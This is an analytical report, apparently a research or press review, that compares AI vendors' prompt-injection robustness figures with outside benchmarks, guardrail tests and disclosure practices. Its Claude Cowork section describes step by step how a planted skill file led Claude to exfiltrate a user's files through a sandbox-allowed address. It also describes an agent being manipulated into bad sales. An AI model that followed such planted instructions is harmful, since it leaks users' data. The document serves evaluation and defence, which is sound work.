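A guardrail can also fail by blocking harmless material. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested guardrails with attacks and harmless prompts. On two kinds of jailbreak, Lakera Guard detected 92% of attacks and LLM Guard 52%, but they flagged 41% to 64% of the harmless prompts of the same kinds. PIGuard and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detected less than 7% of the attacks. These results are for jailbreaks, so the products may do better or worse on prompt injections.

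False alarms matter a lot because hostile documents are rare. Suppose an agent reads a million documents, ten of them hostile, and its guardrail wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The guardrail will stop about 10,000 harmless documents and catch at most ten hostile ones. So a detection rate is nearly useless to a buyer without a false alarm rate.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures how many injections detectors catch when they may flag at most 1% of harmless tool outputs. It also checks whether the test attacks were in the detectors' training data, which is also a concern when labs receive competition data. Only two detectors had enough published information about their training data for this check.

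Test material should also resemble the customer's documents. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests guardrails on legal contracts and pairs the injections with harmless text. Contracts are a hard case because ordinary clauses often override other clauses, which a detector could flag as an attack.

Even the effort to set common standards has ties to sellers. NSS Labs, a product testing company, published a white paper on testing guardrails with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft, according to IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026). AWS and Microsoft sell guardrails, and F5 bought the AI security firm CalypsoAI in 2025, as Otto reported. Their support doesn't make the method wrong, but buyers should judge the method as they would a model test sponsored by AI labs.

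### What should a tester disclose?

A reader could weigh any of these tests much better if the tester disclosed:

- the exact model or product, its settings, and which safeguards were on
- how the tester wrote and chose the attacks, with the full set available to a trusted outsider if it can't be public
- separate results for jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections
- the number of attempts in each scenario, and the results for single attempts as well as for scenarios
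- the judge's rules, and how often people agreed with its verdicts
- results for other models under the same conditions, and for harmless tasks
- who owns the tester, who paid for the test, what the tester sells, which of the tested companies are clients, and who received the attacks or could block publication

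## Did outside tests confirm the vendors' figures?

Outside tests support Anthropic's claim that its models resist prompt injection better than most rivals' models, and several vendors' claims that their newer models resist it better than their older ones. But the tests confirm very few of the attack success rates that vendors report, because outsiders seldom use the same attacks, settings and safeguards as the vendor. In many cases, a vendor's figure and an outside figure can differ and both be correct, because they measure different things.

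### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

Sol is the most capable of GPT-5.6's three versions. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that indirect attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average in its own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In late July, Anthropic had published Sol's results on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

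The 3.77% and the 3.1% look like a match, but the results for the other two versions, Terra and Luna, suggest a coincidence.

| Version | OpenAI's indirect tests, average | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the most resistant version in OpenAI's tests and the least resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark. Allowing 15 attempts would raise the attack success rates of all three versions but probably wouldn't reverse their order.

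OpenAI's training may explain the difference. The company used attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to improve GPT-5.6's defences. If its indirect tests contain similar attacks, all three versions may have learned to resist them without learning to resist the attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan's competitions. The same concern applies to OpenAI's best figure for Sol, a failure rate of about 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct attacks.

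Outside testers found one weakness that OpenAI also measured. OpenAI reports that text imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against Sol. This strategy was the most successful one in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and Dziemian and colleagues rank it among the top three against OpenAI's models. These results support OpenAI's account of the old weakness, but TechRepublic notes that independent testers still need to check how far the improvement carries over to other settings.

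On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was barely better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases, against 20.8%). GPT-6 Astra improved more, but by much less on this benchmark than on OpenAI's own measure. OpenAI's card for Astra puts its resistance to indirect injection at 99.79%, up from 96.23%, and the older figure matches Sol's 3.77% attack success rate. By that measure, attacks succeeded about 18 times less often. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell only from 20.0% to 8.5%, though OpenAI may have used a later edition of the benchmark with different attacks.

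Astra's figure doesn't apply to the whole GPT-6 family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October result for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra.

Some of OpenAI's earlier figures can't be fairly compared with outside tests. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness to known attacks on connectors, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. Radware had stolen data through ChatGPT's Gmail connector, but it used attacks that were new to OpenAI, so its success doesn't contradict a score for known attacks. For GPT-5.2, VentureBeat cites a test in which Promptfoo's attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns of conversation, but those attacks were jailbreaks rather than prompt injections.

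### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In July it published results for 129 browser scenarios with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards. One attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking on, and none succeeded against Opus 5. In September it reported on a test with 110 scenarios, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, or the newer Claude Fable 5.1, but one succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

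No outside group appears to have repeated these tests, which Anthropic developed internally. The closest outside result comes from Trajectory Labs, which had no successful attacks in 720 attempts, in line with Anthropic's result. But Anthropic paid for that test, and the people who wrote the attacks for it had worked against the older Opus 4.7, as had those who wrote Anthropic's 110 scenarios. Neither result shows what would happen if skilled attackers adapted their attacks to the newer models.

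A live bug bounty would be a better check, because participants attack the latest model directly. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic ran one for a week with Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it was still setting up that model's bounty and promised to add the results to the card later.

News coverage can make a claim look better confirmed than it is. Schneier and The Decoder both discussed Opus 5's low rates, but they took the figures from Anthropic's card. Rehberger tested Opus 5 in auto mode himself, but he attacked Claude Code, so his success doesn't contradict the browser result.

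Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", but Anthropic's own results contradict this. Opus 5 did have the lowest attack success rate of any model tested on Gray Swan's benchmark in July. But in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. The gap in coding widened later, when Gray Swan's stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5. The card describes Opus 5 more narrowly, as the most robust model in the Opus class.

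Outside testers have also found, as Anthropic did, that graphical interfaces are a weak spot. Across all models in the Arena, attacks succeeded most often through ordinary tools, but attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often through a graphical interface (1.1%) than through tools (0.6%). Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 also showed high rates for graphical interfaces. In Gray Swan's September benchmark, attackers had a 4.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in a graphical interface, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with tools.

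Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and, in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), called it more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The system card says only that the model did about as well or better on every injection test, and warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *AutoPI* did not test Opus 5.5 because doing so was too expensive.

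### The theft of files from Claude Cowork

Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the Arena, at 0.5%. Yet the security firm PromptArmor stole a user's files from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, while it was running on the same model. VentureBeat describes the attack, which PromptArmor demonstrated within days of the product's launch:

1. The user connects Cowork to a folder on their computer that contains confidential files.
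2. The attacker gets a file into the folder, disguised as a harmless skill, with hidden instructions in it.
3. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions.
4. Claude sends the confidential files out through the web address of Anthropic's own programming interface, which Cowork's sandbox allows.

The user never had to approve the transfer. PromptArmor first demonstrated the attack on Haiku, a smaller Claude model, then showed that it also worked on Opus 4.5.

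Both results can be true. An attack success rate of 0.5% over about 12,000 attempts means that roughly 60 attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, and an attacker needs only one. The competition also couldn't have revealed the flaw in Cowork's sandbox, which was meant to stop data from leaving but trusted an address that an attacker could use. Anthropic could close that route without making the model more resistant to prompt injection.

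VentureBeat goes too far when it equates the theft in PromptArmor's attack with the weakness reported in Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.6, where persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time. Those attackers targeted a newer model in a graphical interface, while PromptArmor used a file and a gap in the sandbox. Nobody has published how often PromptArmor's attack works.

The case also weakens any defence that relies on users noticing an attack. After reviewing Cowork, Willison wrote that it wasn't fair to tell users who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious actions. In this attack, the part the user could see was a document in their own folder.

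### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date". Competitors in the Arena then succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro more often than against any other model, in 8.5% of attempts. The claim and the result do not necessarily conflict, because Google was comparing Gemini 2.5 with its own older models, none of which took part. But the claim would mislead a buyer who took it to mean that Gemini 2.5 was secure compared with other companies' models.

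Google claimed that Gemini 3 had "increased resistance to prompt injections", and outside evidence supports this. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the Arena, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of attacks favoured the newer model, but that can't explain the whole gap. Google gave no absolute rate, so outsiders could check only the direction of the change.

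Results for later Gemini models are mixed. In LivePI, attacks succeeded more often against Gemini 3.1 Pro than against any of the other four models. By September, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result on Gray Swan's benchmark of any model not made by Anthropic. Attackers had a 9.2% chance of beating it within 15 attempts, compared with 24% to 53% for most other companies' models. The newest Google model with an outside result is Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the lowest attack success rate in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, at 2.4% within five attempts. PromptArmor says that no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on the model. This claim partly serves to advertise PromptArmor's attacks, but it also suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon is hard to beat.

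Meta's clearest figures are for LlamaFirewall, a guardrail that combines a classifier called PromptGuard 2 with a second check called AlignmentCheck. According to VentureBeat, the two together reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive attack to get past a PromptGuard classifier in 94% of scenarios. They tested PromptGuard without AlignmentCheck, so their result doesn't refute Meta's, but it is a good reason not to expect a success rate as low as 1.75% against an attacker who adapts.

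Meta also entered SecAlign 70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, in the Arena. Participants had notably more success against it than against the general-purpose Claude and GPT models. Successful attacks on SecAlign became more frequent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, probably because participants had found a strategy that worked and kept using it. Nasr and colleagues' search attack had already beaten SecAlign in 96% of cases. Meta's general-purpose Muse Spark looks stronger. In July it was the most resistant model from outside Anthropic on Gray Swan's benchmark, with a 16.5% attack success rate within 15 attempts.

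### The claims and results side by side

| Vendor's claim | Nearest outside result | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeed | Gray Swan: 3.1% with one attempt, 20.0% within 15 | Not comparable | Different attacks, and the ranking of the three versions doesn't match |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Luna does slightly better than Sol | Gray Swan: 43.9% for Luna, 20.0% for Sol | Contradicts | The order is reversed |
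| OpenAI: the rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: a fall from 20.0% to 8.5% within 15 attempts | Agrees on direction | A much smaller improvement |
| Anthropic: safeguards cut browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% | No known repeat | Unconfirmed | Anthropic's test is internal |
| Anthropic: no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode | Trajectory Labs: none in 720 attempts | Agrees | But Anthropic paid for the test, and the attacks were not adjusted to Opus 5 |
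| Anthropic's Boris Cherny: Opus 5 is the company's least injectable model | Stronger Shade attacker: 90.93% for Opus 5, 19.47% for Sonnet 5 | Contradicts | Holds on Gray Swan's July benchmark but not in coding |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.5 resists attacks better than rivals | Dziemian and colleagues: lowest rate of 13 models, 0.5% | Agrees | All models faced the same rules |
| Same claim | PromptArmor: theft of files from Claude Cowork | Not comparable | One exploit, partly due to the sandbox |
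| Google: Gemini 2.5 is its most secure family so far | Dziemian and colleagues: highest rate of 13 models, 8.5% | Not comparable | No older Gemini model took part |
| Google: Gemini 3 resists injection better than before | Dziemian and colleagues: 16% of reused attacks worked, against 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agrees | The choice of attacks explains only part of the gap |
| Meta: LlamaFirewall cuts attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% | Nasr and colleagues: 94% against a PromptGuard classifier | Not comparable | Adaptive attack on one part of the product |

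### Testers agree more about companies than about models

Claude models did best in the Arena, in LivePI, on Lakera's benchmark and on Alice's first test, so one tester's methods probably don't explain their lead. But these tests covered models from 2025 and early 2026, and PromptArmor's result for Gemini 4 Carbon suggests Google may have caught up since then.

Rankings of models from the same company are less stable. Luna and Sol swap ranks from test to test, and so do Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark in July, attackers had a 2.8% chance of beating Fable 5 within 15 attempts and a 5.5% chance of beating Opus 4.8, but Reco rated Opus 4.8 slightly safer than Fable 5. Reco's score also covers risks such as leaking secrets and wasting resources, which may explain the difference. Models from one company probably share much of their training, so their ranking can depend more on which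 attacks a test uses than on differences between the models.

### Outside rates aren't always higher than the vendor's

Outside tests often don't report higher attack success rates than vendors do, as they nearly always would if vendors simply chose easy tests. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic published a 4.7% success rate for a single attempt, whereas the Arena's was 0.5%. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 78.6% after 200 attempts in a graphical interface, while LivePI found 1.9% outside group chats. Anthropic used selected or highly optimised attacks, while the Arena counted rough drafts and LivePI used fixed templates.

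The rate can change even when the tester and the model stay the same. In July, Gray Swan's benchmark contained 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and attackers had a 2.0% chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and the chance was 4.8%. An older fallback model answered some requests in the second test, but Anthropic found that this made little difference for the two Fable models it checked, so the new attacks were probably harder. A customer comparing the two cards could easily have concluded that Opus 5 had become less secure.

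Gray Swan also discovered that some of its earlier runs labelled as without thinking had in fact used it. For Opus 5 in a graphical interface, the correction raised the published rate without thinking from 0.39% in July to 3.57%. Anyone who had switched thinking off because of the July figure would have been using a setting about nine times as vulnerable as they thought.

### A model's name doesn't identify what was tested

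Anthropic's 0.5% figure for browser attacks on Opus 4.8 applied to Claude in Chrome and Cowork with all their safeguards. VentureBeat notes that developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't get those safeguards. The 31.5% figure is more relevant to a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.8 without adding its own protections.

The model that answers a request can even differ from the one the user chose. In Anthropic's September test, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1. But a cybersecurity classifier had diverted about 64% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, and the attacker succeeded only on those. It failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 can resist it, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. A safeguard against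 cybersecurity misuse had apparently made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

When a vendor attacks a complete product, its results can resemble those of outside researchers. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in one of its offices. GPT-Red got Vendy to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

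## Why is it still hard to compare one vendor with another?

On Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, an attacker's chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in Anthropic's July 2026 card to 4.8% in its September card, whose test covered nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks. A gap of that size between two vendors could therefore come from differences in the tests rather than the models.

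### New scenarios moved every score

Opus 5 was not the only model whose score got worse. The table combines figures from Anthropic's two cards, The Decoder's report on the July chart and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used almost the same enlarged benchmark as Anthropic, with 1,810 attacks rather than 1,804.

| Model | July edition, within 15 attempts | Enlarged edition, within 15 attempts |
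|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The new scenarios were probably much harder. If the 28 old scenarios kept their July average and every scenario counts equally, the nine new ones averaged about 13% for Opus 5 and 49% for Sol.

The change also affects claims about how far one model leads another. In July, Anthropic wrote that attackers were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol as against Opus 5. On the enlarged edition, the ratio is under six, although the gap grew from 18 to 22 percentage points.

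The right baseline for Astra is likewise Sol's 27.0%, not the 20.0% from July. Astra's 8.5% is then about a threefold improvement.

Gray Swan could publish a separate score for the original 28 scenarios, which would show whether a change in a model's score came from the model or only from changes to the test. Exam boards do something similar when they replace questions, keeping some old ones and comparing candidates on those.

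Vendors can also update a model without renaming it. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so the two results for Sol may not come from exactly the same model.

### Models that supplied the attacks score worse

The benchmark's attacks come from Gray Swan's competitions, and models that were targets in those competitions tend to do worse on it. Anthropic's July chart included Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a note that the model's result wasn't directly comparable for this reason. By September, Anthropic had stopped reporting results for models that had been targets, which also allowed it to use the newer attacks.

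This is fairer, but it removes some of the older models that a reader would want as a baseline. It may not remove all of the bias either, since a new model can share weaknesses with its predecessors. In the Arena, for example, attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Claude Opus 4.5 more often than attacks that had beaten other companies' models did. A company whose older models were frequent targets could therefore be at a disadvantage even if nobody attacked its new model in the competition.

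Testers also don't always use the same scenarios for every model. Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8 on graphical interfaces, where attacks on Fable 5.1 had their highest success rate.

### Safeguards differ between vendors

On the IPI benchmark, Claude models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic built against prompt injection. Rival models ran on their public services, which may include such protections. This difference can only have helped the rivals, so it doesn't explain why Claude models did better.

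Anthropic's setup also changed between the two cards. In September, Gray Swan had to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic says it now requires this of all external evaluations because its models have become more capable. This is a reasonable precaution against misuse, but it means outside testers can no longer measure the model by itself.

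OpenAI describes the version of Astra that Gray Swan tested as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". It doesn't specify which safeguards were on, or whether Sol had them too. If Sol didn't have them, some of the improvement from 27.0% to 8.5% is due to the safeguards.

### Sometimes another model answers

On the IPI benchmark, the fallback model, the older Claude Opus 4.8, answered roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs and 23% of all its runs. This made no visible difference to the result, as attackers succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself.

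Fable 5.1's score of 1.0% within 15 attempts rests on only five successes. Even if all the runs were independent, the usual 95% interval for a count of five would be about 1.6 to 11.7, so the true rate per attempt could be anywhere from about a third of the measured rate to more than twice it.

In other tests the fallback model largely determined the result. When Gray Swan ran its older Shade attacker on coding tasks, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, gave 95% of the valid responses credited to Fable 5.1, 57% of those credited to Opus 5 and none of those credited to Claude Sonnet 5. Attackers succeeded 9.26% of the time in the results listed for Fable 5.1, but never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Comparing the table's results for Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 therefore mostly compares Opus 4.8 with Sonnet 5.

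The browser test without safeguards had a similar problem. Opus 4.8 handled about 11% of the attempts meant for Fable 5.1 and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. By that count, attacks succeeded in about 17% of the attempts that Opus 4.8 handled and 0.9% of those that stayed with Fable 5.1, though the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8.

Outside testers have trouble telling which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because they couldn't readily tell whether it or a lesser model had answered. On the programming benchmark ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to a lesser model was 100%.

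A rate that includes fallbacks is the right one for someone who uses the product, provided the test resembles their work. A company whose staff write ordinary business software will probably trigger the cybersecurity classifier less often than a benchmark full of simulated attacks does.

### A default setting nearly erased a difference

Gray Swan's mislabelled "without thinking" runs resulted from a change in Anthropic's programming interface, which had begun to switch thinking on whenever a tester didn't set the option.

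The correction changed the comparison between two of Anthropic's models. In July, with thinking supposedly off, attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 0.39% of the time against Opus 5 and 6.04% against Sonnet 5, a 15-fold difference. The September figures are 3.57% and 4.86%. Anthropic had also begun to include fallbacks by then, but they seem too rare in this setting to explain much of the change.

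If an experienced tester working with the vendor can make this mistake, an outsider comparing five vendors' interfaces, each with its own defaults, could easily make it too.

### What the vendors disclose

Early in 2026, VentureBeat compared what three vendors disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Only Anthropic gave attack success rates for separate settings, showed how they rose with repeated attempts and compared results with safeguards on and off. In May, VentureBeat again found that only Anthropic separated the settings. The table updates the comparison with the September cards for Fable 5.1 and Astra, but the Google entries still come from VentureBeat's earlier comparison.

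| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Separate rates for coding, tools, graphical interfaces and browsers | One combined rate for coding, tools and graphical interfaces | Relative improvements only |
| Attempts | 1, 10 and 15 on the IPI benchmark; 200 with Shade; 10 in the browser | 1, 10 and 15 on the IPI benchmark; an average per query in its own tests | Not published |
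| Safeguards | Rates with and without them for Shade and the browser | On for the IPI benchmark, with no rate for the model without them | Not published |
| Who ran the tests | Gray Swan; Anthropic for the browser | Gray Swan; OpenAI for its own tests | Four outside testers for safety in general, including the UK's AI Security Institute |

OpenAI's reporting has improved most since the first comparison, because it now shows the effect of repeated attempts. Google has published at least one absolute figure, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker, but other vendors have no matching result.

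When and where results are published also varies. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI added its injection results for GPT-5.6 to an existing system card on 3 August. For Astra, it published the figures in the full card, but its shorter *Safety overview* (2026), from the same day, says only that the model is "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than Sol.

It can be hard to tell even who ran a test. In the July card, Anthropic wrote that "we" selected the attacks for the IPI benchmark and evaluated the Claude models. In September, it credited Gray Swan with both tasks. The division of work may have changed, or Anthropic may have described it more carefully.

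### A shared measure, almost

Anthropic and OpenAI now both publish results on the IPI benchmark. Their September cards came out two days apart and report tests with nearly the same attacks, so they are the closest thing to a direct comparison between vendors' own publications.

| Model | Attacker's chance within 15 attempts | Published by | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic | Blocking classifiers, but none specific to injection |
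| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI | On, but not specified |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic | Whatever Google's public service includes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI | Not stated |

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 4.8% are fairly comparable. The known difference in safeguards favours Astra if it favours either, so Opus 5 probably resists this collection of attacks better. Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash are only 0.7 percentage points apart, which is too close to rank them. Anthropic reports that every model in its chart used extended thinking, while OpenAI gives no reasoning setting for Astra, and a difference in that setting alone could account for the gap.

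Neither company says whether an attack counts only if it also stays hidden from the user, as Gray Swan's original competition required. If the benchmark kept that rule, the models may take the harmful action more often than these rates show.

Google and Meta do not appear to publish their own IPI results. The figures for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark come from Anthropic's cards. Meta helped build the competition behind the benchmark, but nobody from Google co-wrote the paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), so Google has less reason to treat the benchmark as its own standard.

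The September comparison is already becoming outdated, because Anthropic issued a card for its next models in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists prompt injection among the card's subjects.

### What would a fairer comparison cost?

A common benchmark is the most obvious remedy, and the IPI benchmark is close to becoming one. Its main drawback is that vendors will train for it, whether or not they mean to. OpenAI keeps an internal copy of the Arena. In a test on that copy, GPT-Red, the attacker OpenAI uses in training, found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI states that these scenarios differed from those it used to train GPT-Red, which is the right precaution. But a company that can run a close copy of the benchmark at any time can also keep whichever training method scores best on it, without training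 on the benchmark's own scenarios.

A shared test can also stop being useful quickly. In November 2025, attacks still succeeded fairly often against Claude Opus 4.5 on the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark. By July 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. Dropping a test that every model passes is sensible, but buyers then lose the continuous series of scores they would use to follow a vendor's progress.

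Vendors could also agree on a fixed number of attempts. This would take almost no effort and would stop one company from quoting results for a single attempt while another quotes results for 200. It would help less with adaptive tests, where the attacker's preparation can matter more than the number of attempts, as the two versions of Shade showed. A fair limit would also have to cover the attacker's training, computing power and knowledge of the target, and Gray Swan would have to put equal effort into training against each vendor's models.

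Secret test sets, such as CAISI's HijackEval, make it harder for vendors to deliberately train on the test, but outsiders have to trust that the tester hasn't made mistakes like those Shaw found in another benchmark. The attacks also aren't fully secret if the tester uses a vendor's public service, because every attack passes through the vendor's computers. Contracts can forbid the vendor to keep or study the attacks, but an outsider would struggle to verify that it complied.

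Testing whole products would settle the arguments about safeguards and fallback models, because the tester would use what customers get. It would also catch flaws outside the model, such as the gap in Claude Cowork's sandbox. But products change often, so the results would soon be out of date, and a bad score wouldn't show which part had failed. Products also have different abilities. A browser agent that can't send messages will look safer than one that can, so a fair comparison would also have to measure how much useful work each one does.

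Reporting standards are the easiest remedy because vendors could keep their own tests. For each rate, a vendor would state the edition of the benchmark, the thinking setting, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the share of answers that came from another model. Anthropic's September card already includes most of this, which makes its problems easy to identify. A voluntary standard is weak because this kind of disclosure invites criticism. After Anthropic published a browser rate without safeguards, VentureBeat ran a headline about agents hijacked 31.5% of the time. A vendor that published only "significantly more robust" would have given VentureBeat no figure to quote. Vendors will have more reason to disclose such figures if large customers or regulators require them from everyone.
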